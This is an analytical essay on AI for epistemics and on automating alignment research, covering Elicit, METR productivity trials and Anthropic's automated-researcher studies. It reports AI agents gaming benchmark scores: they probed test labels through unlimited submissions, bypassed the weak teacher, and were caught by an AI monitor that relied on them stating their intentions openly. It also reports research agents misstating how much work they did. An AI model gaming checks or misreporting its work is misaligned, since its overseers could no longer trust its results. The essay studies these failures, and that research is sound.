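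These methods also differ in how long their benefits last. In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, written for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden warns that many short-term improvements will not matter after a couple of years. One reason is what AI researchers call the bitter lesson: methods that use more computing power tend to overtake methods that rely on human expertise. The other is that large companies will do some of the work, such as making AI systems generally good at long tasks, better. Both reasons apply to hand-built scaffolding. Finnveden prefers projects that become more productive with more computing power, such as having AI systems write large numbers of forecasting questions and later look up the answers.

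Finnveden would also rather fund systems that can take on flexible tasks, such as policy analysis, than tools with a narrow use. Additional AI labor keeps adding value on flexible tasks, whereas a tool that finds and combines medical trials could do its job perfectly and still barely speed up strategic work as a whole.

### Understanding and building

Finnveden distinguishes *understanding* the world from *building* new technologies, and argues that the two need different methods. If he is right, better methods for understanding might not help much with building, so it might be possible to speed up epistemic AI without speeding up everything else.

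But his point that builders get quicker feedback also suggests that building will be easier to automate. A developer can check in seconds whether a program passes its tests, while a judgment about how a rival government will react may take years to check, if anyone can check it at all. Left alone, AI companies will probably automate their own engineering before they automate good strategic advice. Carlsmith has a similar worry about "uneven capability arrival", in which AI systems become able to do capabilities research much earlier than they become able to help with safety.

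Finnveden suggests two ways to counter this. One is to practice on tasks that depend on understanding, such as forecasting, and improve the systems over many rounds. The other is scalable oversight, methods that let people or weaker AI systems judge the work of more capable ones. Finnveden expects these methods to favor understanding over building, because they should help most where feedback is poor.

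He points out that scalable oversight is also a central topic in alignment research. The border between the two fields is therefore less clear than Forethought's clusters imply. A method that lets a minister check an AI system's reasoning about a treaty might also let a researcher check an AI system's reasoning about its own safety, and a grant for such a method would count towards both fields.

### How developers and safety institutes describe these uses

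*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls automated alignment research a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence. OpenAI's former superalignment team aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then run it with vast amounts of computing power.

Bowkis and colleagues treat good judgment as something that automated researchers need and may lack, and they do not list reasoning tools as a separate use of AI labor. Many alignment research tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgment on them is systematically flawed, so they conclude that developers must train agents to do such tasks reliably. These tasks are much like the ones Finnveden puts under understanding.

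One response is to begin with tasks that are easier to check. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents that work on known faults such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), where tests chosen in advance determine whether a fix works. This approach requires much less judgment, but it leaves out the tasks that most worry Bowkis and colleagues.

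Anthropic addresses reasoning in the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. It wants Claude to help people "be smarter and saner" and see more truly by their own standards. Its main concern is to avoid damage, since a model that talks to huge numbers of people could make their opinions more alike or leave them too dependent on it. Anthropic accepts that people will rely on AI for information, as they do on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, but wants their trust to depend on whether the AI deserves it. In Carlsmith's terms, most of this is backdrop capacity. A developer can pursue it through every conversation its model has, with little extra time from safety researchers, so Carlsmith's doubts about giving it dedicated effort apply less to this approach.

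Forethought's list has also moved towards everyday reasoning. Its design sketches (Forethought, 2026) have separate groups for public knowledge, personal decisions and strategic awareness, and two more for coordination and trust. The tools for personal decisions include a coach that asks probing questions and a program that warns people when they are about to do something they might regret.

The table compares the main proposals. Bowkis and colleagues do not use the word "epistemic", so their row shows the closest equivalent.

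| Source | What counts as epistemic | What it feeds | How directly | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, security factors | Forecasts, risk tests, safety cases, advice | Risk evaluation and capability restraint | Directly for evaluation, through leaders' decisions for restraint | Below automated alignment research |
| Carlsmith, backdrop capacity | Public debate, general forecasting, wisdom | All three security factors | Diffusely | Not a focus for safety efforts |
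| Forethought, three clusters | Forecasting, fact-checking, philosophy | The choice of strategy | Through agreement and action by others | Level with the other clusters |
| Finnveden for Forethought | Forecasting, policy, strategy, philosophy | Decisions, especially at AI companies and in governments | Through the people who decide | High, with no ranking against alignment research |
| Bowkis and colleagues | Judgment on tasks without clear criteria | Automated alignment research | Directly, as part of the research | A requirement, with no separate rank |
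| Anthropic | Honest help that preserves users' independence | Users' reasoning and public debate | Diffusely, through conversations | One aim among many |

Work that contributes directly to safety can have less effect than work that contributes indirectly. An automated alignment researcher can produce results that nobody can trust, while a single forecast might persuade a government to delay a dangerous project by a year. But the forecast has to be accurate, reach the right people, convince them and change what they do. If each of these steps had an even chance of happening given the ones before it, the forecast would have a one in sixteen chance of succeeding.

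## AI assistants for alignment researchers

The most modest way to use AI in alignment research is to give researchers an assistant. The researcher still chooses the question and decides which results to believe, while the assistant does some of the work in between. This makes mistakes easier to notice than if an agent ran the whole project, but it also limits how much AI can speed up the work.

### One project from question to paper

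Suppose a researcher wants to know whether training a chatbot to be less sycophantic in one subject also makes it less sycophantic in another. She trains it to stop praising bad essays, then tests whether it has also stopped agreeing with users' mistaken medical theories. An AI assistant could help with every step of this project, but it could also make mistakes in any of them.

| Step | What the assistant does | A possible error | How the error would show |
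|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Finds and summarises earlier work on sycophancy | It misses a paper that already answers the question | A colleague or reviewer mentions the paper, perhaps months later |
| Choosing a hypothesis | Lists reasons why the cure might or might not carry over | It leaves out a likely one, such as the chatbot becoming harsher about everything | Perhaps never, unless the results look odd |
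| Coding | Writes the programs that train the chatbot and score its answers | Some of the medical test questions end up in the training data | The program runs normally, but the scores look too good |
| Running | Starts training runs and restarts any that crash | It restarts one with a different setting | Someone compares the records of two runs that should match |
| Interpreting | Draws graphs and suggests an explanation | It reports an average that hides bad answers about vaccines | Someone reads the chatbot's actual answers |
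| Checking | Looks for bugs and repeats the experiment | It makes the same mistake again and reports no problem | Another team gets a different result |
| Writing | Drafts the paper | It claims that the cure works in every subject | A careful reader compares the claim with the data |

An error that crashes a program does little harm, because the researcher learns of it at once. The leaked test questions are much worse because they make the results look excellent. The researcher concludes that the cure works on new questions when the chatbot has only memorised the answers, and a developer who relies on her paper will then think its product is safer than it is.

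AI assistants' errors in reading papers have become harder to spot as the tools have improved. Ought's *Elicit*, a progress report and plan from 2022, describes an early version of the tool that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer a user's question in one sentence from a paper's abstract. GPT-3 sometimes made up an answer, even though it had the whole abstract. Extra training made the answers more relevant but at first made made-up ones more common. A user could catch such an error by reading the abstract, but doing that for every paper would use up much of the time saved.

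In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Elicit co-founder Andreas Stuhlmüller described a newer kind of error. His team told several research agents to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug, then asked how many they had really analysed. The typical reply was an apology for not having done all 100. The test was informal and Elicit sells a rival product, but a user who read only the finished analysis would not have known that anything was missing, and checking individual citations would not have helped. Elicit's remedy is to have the agent write a short program that applies the same step to every paper, so that ordinary software ensures none are skipped.

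### From Ought to Elicit

Elicit's history helps test whether a reasoning tool built to advance AI safety ends up helping alignment researchers. In 2022 Ought, Elicit's developer, had ten people and described its work as a "product-driven approach to AI alignment". It started with literature reviews because around 30% of the researchers who signed up said they most needed help there, far more than named anything else. Elicit split a review into about ten smaller tasks, including ranking papers by how likely they were to answer the question, picking out randomised trials, extracting details such as who took part, and looking for later papers that criticised the methods.

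Ought hoped that a good research assistant would lead to more and better thinking about many subjects, including alignment and AI governance. It also hoped to show that developers could build capable AI from steps that people can understand and check, an approach called process supervision. Elicit could speed up alignment research only if alignment researchers used it, but it could demonstrate process supervision without them.

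A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether Elicit might speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Ought replied that a tool useful enough to make a large difference to capabilities should be very useful for safety too. That seems right, but a tool that makes both fields 20% faster brings dangerous systems closer without leaving safety researchers any better prepared for them. Ought planned to help safety more than capabilities by supporting safety researchers, especially those doing conceptual work, but admitted that it was "not doing this very well today".

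One reason may be that Elicit worked best on empirical questions of the form "What are the effects of X on Y?", which are common in medicine and economics. A researcher trying to work out what it would mean for an AI system to be honest will find few relevant trials.

In September 2023 Ought announced the spin-off of Elicit, which took over Ought's intellectual property and most of its staff (Ought, 2023). Board members Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt (the co-author of Forethought's proposals) made the decision. They wanted Elicit to be able to raise money and grow, and expected Ought to do very little for the next few years.

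Elicit grew from about 1,500 monthly users in early 2022 to, by its own count, over 200,000 when it announced its first $9 million of funding. It named OpenAI, Genentech and Novartis among its users' employers, but it is unclear from this whether the users at OpenAI worked on safety or on capabilities. Elicit's October 2023 statement on AI safety still included support for technical alignment research, but as the narrowest of several aims, which extended to helping people behave more wisely in general. In February 2025 Elicit raised another $22 million to expand beyond academia.

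In 2026 academics were still Elicit's largest group of users, but the company was working with seven of the 20 largest life-science companies, according to The Cognitive Revolution. The announcement of its newest product, Elicit Research Agent, describes six customers. Four work for drug companies, one runs a strategy consultancy and one is a patent attorney. Elicit tested the agent on advice about drug development and says it covered 76.7% of the key considerations, compared with 68.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Elicit designed the test itself, and a high score on choosing a clinical trial's outcomes doesn't show that the agent can judge an experiment on deception.

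Alignment researchers can use Elicit as other academics do, and safety funders don't have to pay for its development because companies now do. Its commercial growth is evidence of demand from drug companies, but very weak evidence about the pace of alignment research.

### Do alignment researchers use assistants?

Alignment researchers use AI for coding. *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, a guide written partly for people starting the MATS training program for new alignment researchers, lists AI coding tools alongside ordinary terminal tools.

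The evidence for literature tools is older and thinner. In 2022 Ought could connect at least 8% of Elicit's users, about 120 people, to effective altruism or the rationality community. Many alignment researchers come from these communities, but some of the 120 probably worked on global poverty or animal welfare. Ought also worked closely with CSET, an AI policy research center in Washington, whose researchers cited Elicit in three publications. This is better evidence that Elicit helped policy research than that it helped alignment research.

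PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) cites an Anthropic survey of 1,260 social scientists, in which more than 80% had tried a chatbot in their research but only 20% had adopted coding agents. Adoption of coding agents is probably higher among alignment researchers who program every day, but there seems to be no comparable survey of them.

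### The limit set by unassisted work

Even a very fast assistant speeds up only the tasks it can do. Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out the benefit of speeding up one part of a program, gives the total gain:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original working time that the assistant helps with, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose the sycophancy project takes 100 hours, and an assistant makes 60 hours of that work ten times faster. Those 60 hours shrink to 6, the other 40 are unchanged, and the project takes 46 hours, so the researcher works 2.17 times as fast. Even if the assistant did its part instantly, the project would still take 40 hours, so the speedup cannot exceed 2.5 times.

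The share of work time that a tool can speed up, f, varies widely between tools. The researcher who spent 10% of a project stage looking for readings could complete that stage at most 1.11 times as fast with a literature tool. The interviewee who spent six hours of an eight- or nine-hour day coding could work three to four times as fast if the coding took no time.

With the coding assistant, the researcher spends 87% of the sycophancy project, or 40 hours, choosing hypotheses, interpreting results and checking them. Making the coding instant would save another 6 hours, while a tool that cut those 40 hours by a quarter would save 10. As coding gets faster, judgment and checking become the bottleneck, so tools that help with them become more valuable.

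The formula assumes that the assistant creates no new work for the researcher. If she spends 14 extra hours looking for mistakes in its code, the project takes 60 hours and the gain falls to 1.67. The formula also assumes that she does the same project as before. In practice, people are tempted to run more experiments when each one takes less work, and the extra experiments may or may not improve the research.

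### What trials with programmers found

The best measurements of how much AI assistants help come from software development. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects (summarised on the programmer Willison's blog). The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Yet they believed AI had saved them time, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points on average.

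The trial used tools from early 2025, so its main result is now out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the original developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include no effect, ranging from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the original developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

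METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably made this worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than its estimates but can't say by how much.

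Reluctance to work without AI suggests that it helps, but doesn't measure productivity. The developers in the 2025 trial also liked their AI tools, but worked more slowly with them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of a whole company, which avoids the problem of recruiting volunteers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set the engineers a goal of doubling their output of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

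AI does not account for all of that, since other things changed at the company too. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, adjusting for changes in the output of the developer's colleagues over the same months. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the remaining gain came gradually as they used it more, so a trial of a few weeks could miss much of the benefit.

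However, the study did not randomly assign who used AI or how heavily, so productive developers may simply have used it more. Two methods that compare developers only with colleagues who had not yet started using it gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He et al. think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

In the study, humans also checked a smaller share of code as it became easier to produce. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated tools took over much of the reviewing.

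This did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues add that these indicators can miss defects and that they could not measure how much the extra code achieved.

An alignment team that cut back on review in the same way would take a greater risk. When a company's software fails, customers complain and engineers fix it. But if a bug in the sycophancy project makes the cure look more effective than it is, no customer notices, and other researchers may build on the result.

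### Reported gains and research value

Surveys cover more kinds of work than trials do, but they measure what people believe. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent thought that AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much value they produced with AI were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times as much as without it, depending on how the question was worded.

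METR expected such a gap because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of two days, but if the display doesn't help her understand the data, the project has gained almost nothing. For alignment research, value is a better measure than speed.

Some respondents probably gave answers that were too high even on the value questions. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least tenfold gains on two or more of these questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been the most likely to respond.

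METR's own employees, whose work may be the closest to alignment research, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff know about the 2025 trial and correct for overconfidence. They may also have overcorrected, or do work that AI helps with less.

### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", according to its own metrics (Fortune, 2026). Such a system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

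Those metrics cover a wider range of research work than the trials with programmers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rates rose between January and July on tasks of several lengths. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An assistant that needs help partway through can still save a researcher most of a day, but only if she follows its progress well enough to know when to step in.

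An AI classifier decided whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably excluded much of the work that matters most in alignment. A classifier can check whether a training program runs, but it would be much harder for it to judge whether a chatbot has stopped flattering people or has only learned to flatter them more subtly.

The agents helped most with practical work, such as fixing problems with OpenAI's research computers. Attendance fell at several teams' help sessions for researchers, and one team stopped its sessions to work on other improvements. Each researcher also ran more experiments, although researchers had more computing power as well. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

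OpenAI itself doubts that overall research will speed up as much as these measures suggest. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks, as Amdahl's law predicts. Its figures cover everyone in its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and it gives no separate results for alignment researchers.

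### The missing trial

No one appears to have published a randomised trial of an AI assistant with alignment researchers. Ought listed a trial of Elicit among its ideas in 2022, but no results seem to have followed. The 1.46-fold speedup among programmers is a reasonable guess for the coding part of an alignment project, but not for the whole project. If coding takes 60 of 100 hours and becomes 1.46 times as fast, the project becomes only 1.23 times as fast.

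A trial would have to avoid the problem that spoiled METR's second one, in which developers withheld the tasks best suited to AI. METR suggests giving everyone the same fixed tasks. For alignment, the organisers could prepare a set of finished experiments and plant errors in some of them, such as test questions that leaked into the training data. They would randomly choose which researchers had an assistant and ask every researcher which results to believe. Because the organisers would know where the errors were, they could score the answers and find out whether the assistant improved the researchers' judgment as well as their speed.

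## AI systems that carry out alignment research

An automated alignment researcher runs a whole project instead of helping a person with one, so it substitutes for human labor on that project. The field may still produce more research, because agents can try ideas that nobody had time for and human researchers can work on something else.

When agents automate part of alignment research, whether a researcher becomes more valuable depends on what work remains and whether they are good at it. Suppose a team spends half its time inventing training methods that make models less deceptive and the other half designing tests for deception. If agents take over the inventing, a new researcher who is good only at inventing methods adds very little, but one who designs good tests adds more than before, because hundreds of the agents' experiments now rely on each test.

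So far, agents have done best where a computer can score the result. Carlsmith calls this "number-go-up" research, because success means improving a clear numerical measure. He contrasts it with normal science, where experts judge whether an experiment is interesting and fits a hypothesis, and with conceptual research, where people can do little more than think hard about whether an argument is right. He classes much of alignment research as normal science and some as conceptual. Anthropic designed its experiments with automated researchers to be number-go-up research.

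### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Researchers study scalable oversight on a small scale through weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model stands in for human supervisors and a more capable model stands in for the AI system they supervise. The strong model learns from training examples labeled by the weak model, which makes many mistakes. The strong model's resulting performance can range from no better than the weak model's to as good as if every label had been correct.

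In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to a team of AI agents. They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70%, and the ceiling is 80%, then the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5.

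The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings on a forum and borrowing each other's code, and reached 0.97. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

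The comparison favors the agents. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning published methods while the agents could invent new ones. The $18,000 also leaves out the salaries of the people who built the task. But the gap is too large for these differences to explain easily. One of the agents' simpler methods, which scored 0.68, trains the student first on the examples where the teacher was most confident and then on all of them. Each training run took less than two hours, so a person could have tried this in a day, but the agents had the advantage of being able to try a great many such ideas.

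A method that works on one dataset may exploit something peculiar to it, so Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on new tasks, adjusting the settings but not the methods themselves. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on checking answers to math problems and 0.47 on checking computer programs, which was still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on math but made performance on coding worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's own untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

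The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the system that trains Anthropic's commercial models. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested at this scale. The researchers suspect that they read the large model's preferences too crudely and that a better version might work.

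The agents also gamed the score. On math, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the strong model to pick it, which made the teacher irrelevant. On coding, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some agents took advantage of unlimited submissions to learn the correct labels, by changing a single answer and checking whether the score went up. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, and Wen and colleagues kept math and coding out of the main contest because agents found too many ways to solve them without the teacher.

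Unlimited submissions probably also raised the 0.97 a little, because the agents got feedback from the test set throughout and could adjust their methods to it. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was as tight as around ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

People also influenced where the agents looked by giving each one a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the data or using tools that examine a model's internal workings. Agents without these starting points soon converged on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score, compared with more than four times for the agents that had them. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called proposing directions the only meaningful role that people played in this research. That overlooks the people who built the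 task and caught the cheating, but he was right to ask next when AI systems will be able to propose good directions themselves.

### Fixing known faults

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had automated a narrower job a month earlier. A person or an auditing tool gives its agent one example of a model's unsafe behavior. The agent writes similar requests that might trigger the same behavior, adds harmless look-alikes so that the model does not learn to refuse everything, and trains the model on a mixture of the two. On an outside test of sycophancy, one model's failure rate fell from 68% to 42%, with almost no change in its general knowledge. The gains were much smaller on a second model, where the agent had to devote 85% of the training data to preserving general abilities.

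In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which they gave agents more freedom and ten faults to fix, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and hallucination. (Their paper on the same study has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.) For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, using a literature survey that other agents had already prepared. An agent would propose a training method, describe it in a short paper before seeing any results, and submit its code to an AI monitor that rejected forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent would then train a small open model for about half an hour, and a separate program would score the result.

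The score for each fault combined three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions (for three benchmarks, the cube root of their product), so an agent could not score well by excelling on one benchmark and ignoring another. For example, a method that closes half the gap on every benchmark scores 0.5, but one that closes 0.9, 0.6 and 0 of the gap scores 0, even though its ordinary average is also 0.5.

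This choice matters because agents that optimize for a single benchmark tend to overfit to it. In a side experiment, a team of agents tried to make a model resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text the model is processing. The agents saw scores from only one benchmark, and their best method closed 71% of the gap on it. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other.

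The agents did much better when they had several benchmarks to satisfy. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. Chen and colleagues also held out one benchmark per fault that the agents never saw, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly worked when tested with Petri, a tool in which an AI model invents new scenarios to provoke bad behavior and grades the responses.

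The headline results obscure a decline in scores for following instructions, which fell under all ten winning methods and by 9.5 to 12 points under five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's math, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, but these methods passed because the test could reliably detect only drops of about 11 to 13 points.

A higher score also did not always mean better behavior. Petri grades run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. For deception, one of the lowest-scoring methods got a grade of 8.1, a mid-ranked one got 5.4 and the top-scoring one got 5.7. For prompt injection, too, nearly all of the improvement came in the lower half of the ranking. This is weak evidence, because Chen and colleagues made the comparison for only two faults, with four methods each. If the pattern holds generally, much of the agents' later searching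 raised their scores without making the models noticeably safer.

The last experiment was closer to how a company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. That is impressive for so little data. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to improve its score on the same audit that produced the 65%, and Anthropic's full training has to deal with far more than ten faults.

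### Human ideas and agents' ideas

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with people. They paid 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, to propose methods for seven of the ten faults. The researchers submitted 30 ideas and could spend up to eight hours on each. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

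The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the human researchers could not run an experiment and use the result to try again. The agents did that about 150 times per fault, and their figure is the best of all those attempts. The best of many noisy scores overstates how well the method works. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about 5 points (one standard deviation), the highest score would be roughly 13 points too high. The agents also had little to beat on three of the seven faults, where no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

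Anthropic's chart for deception makes the agents' advantage over people look larger than it was. It shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and people closing 20%, but the 85% averages the winning methods from several runs, while the 20% averages six human ideas. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea. The two were also very similar, since both trained the model to answer a question under pressure the same way it would answer a neutral version.

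In the more useful experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 teams of agents with one human idea each and compared them with 30 teams that chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. On jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving harmful help), the researchers also gave each of a team's five agents a different human idea. Those teams explored more widely at first, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and their final scores were no better.

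Human ideas and agents' searching look like substitutes here by the marginal-product test. On deception, a human idea that nobody developed further closed 20% of the gap on average, but giving such an idea to a team of agents did not measurably improve their results. This is evidence against human guidance being a complement to automated research, at least for faults that researchers have already studied and measured.

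A person's idea added little because the agents already had access to thousands of other people's ideas, so the result does not show that they could do without human research. Every team began by reading the published literature, and 98% of the methods for sycophancy built on one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the sycophancy gap instead of 29.4%, though this test was run only once.

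A written proposal at the start is also a limited kind of guidance, because nobody watched the agents work and pointed out mistakes, as an academic adviser might. In the April study, even vague directions helped because they stopped the agents from all trying the same thing. The limited guidance or the shared survey of the literature may explain why directions made so little difference in August, but no experiment has separated the two explanations.

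### Research without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions that had no numerical target. In what the paper calls a shadow evaluation, an agent was given the central question of each of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote each paper then reviewed the agent's work as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agent could not look up the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

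One question, from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was whether one could measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. These traits matter for alignment because they affect, for example, how readily a model cheats during training. The other question was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for experiments.

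The agents handled the engineering very well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented computers that kept crashing and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made a prediction beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those the human authors had started with, but gave up on them too quickly. The agent studying personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches in its first 14 hours, dropped them all after small experiments, and spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that what it had been looking for did not exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap". The agents' own AI reviewer rejected every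 draft, often for the same reasons as the human reviewers. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The August study used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a weaker model does not explain the difference. The software around the model and the number of attempts also differed, but the lack of a score probably mattered most. Without one, the August agents had to decide whether a disappointing result meant that the idea was wrong or that the experiment was too small, and they usually decided badly. An agent with a score can tell within the hour that a method has failed and move on.

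Two papers are a very small sample, however. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had six days for questions that took people months, and the instructions required a paper even if they had nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. To check whether their software had caused the agents' mistakes, they gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol, running on OpenAI's software. GPT-5.6 Sol used more realistic data but spent its whole budget in just over two days, and it made most of the same mistakes.

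Work rejected from NeurIPS can still be useful, and the reviewers found a few minor results interesting. For example, training a model to copy only the *style* of a misaligned AI did not make the model misbehave more broadly. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, which may well do better.

Their work comes from outside Anthropic, but it sets a different kind of task, so it does not replicate Anthropic's studies. The August and April studies share two authors and address different problems, so the August study is not an independent replication of the April one. Anthropic has published the code for both, so other groups can run the experiments. Replication by an outside team would be especially valuable for the April study, because its best result comes from one team of agents on one dataset.

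### Dividing the work between people and agents

The table shows who did each part of the research. The biggest difference is in the second row.

| Part of the research | Anthropic's April and August studies | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People | People |
| Defining success | People, as a numerical score | Mostly the agent, which had to judge what was worth publishing |
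| Proposing methods | Agents | The agent |
| Running experiments | Agents | The agent |
| Deciding what to abandon | Agents, using the score | The agent, using AI reviews |
| Checking the result | People, using tests that the agents had not seen | The original papers' authors |

For now, it seems best for people to choose the problems, build the measures and check the results, while agents search for methods. Wen and colleagues similarly recommend handing well-specified problems to agents so that people can spend more time on vaguer and riskier ones. They expect designing evaluations to become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

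Building a good measure is slow. Chen and colleagues read about 25 questions and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark. For each fault, they also had to find several benchmarks that measured it in different ways, because methods developed on a single benchmark would not have worked elsewhere. As with assistants, the time people need for the remaining tasks limits how much the whole field can speed up.

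Checking the agents' work was fairly easy in these studies. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. They expect checking to become harder if developers reward agents only for results, because the agents may then find methods that work for reasons nobody understands. In the August study, an AI monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and none of the cheating produced a winning method. But the monitor relied partly on agents stating their intentions openly in their written reasoning, which future models may not do. Bowkis and colleagues warn that serious errors could go unnoticed where human judgment is the only check.

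Carlsmith distinguishes automating alignment research from handing it off completely. Short of a complete handoff, agents could keep working while people review results as they come in and step in only when they see a problem. People would then still affect the quality of the research without holding up each experiment for approval.

Agents may eventually take over some of the measuring and checking as well. The A3 agent already writes its own test cases from a single example. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment found many of the same flaws as the experts, but they were given only bad papers, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have rejected good ones too.

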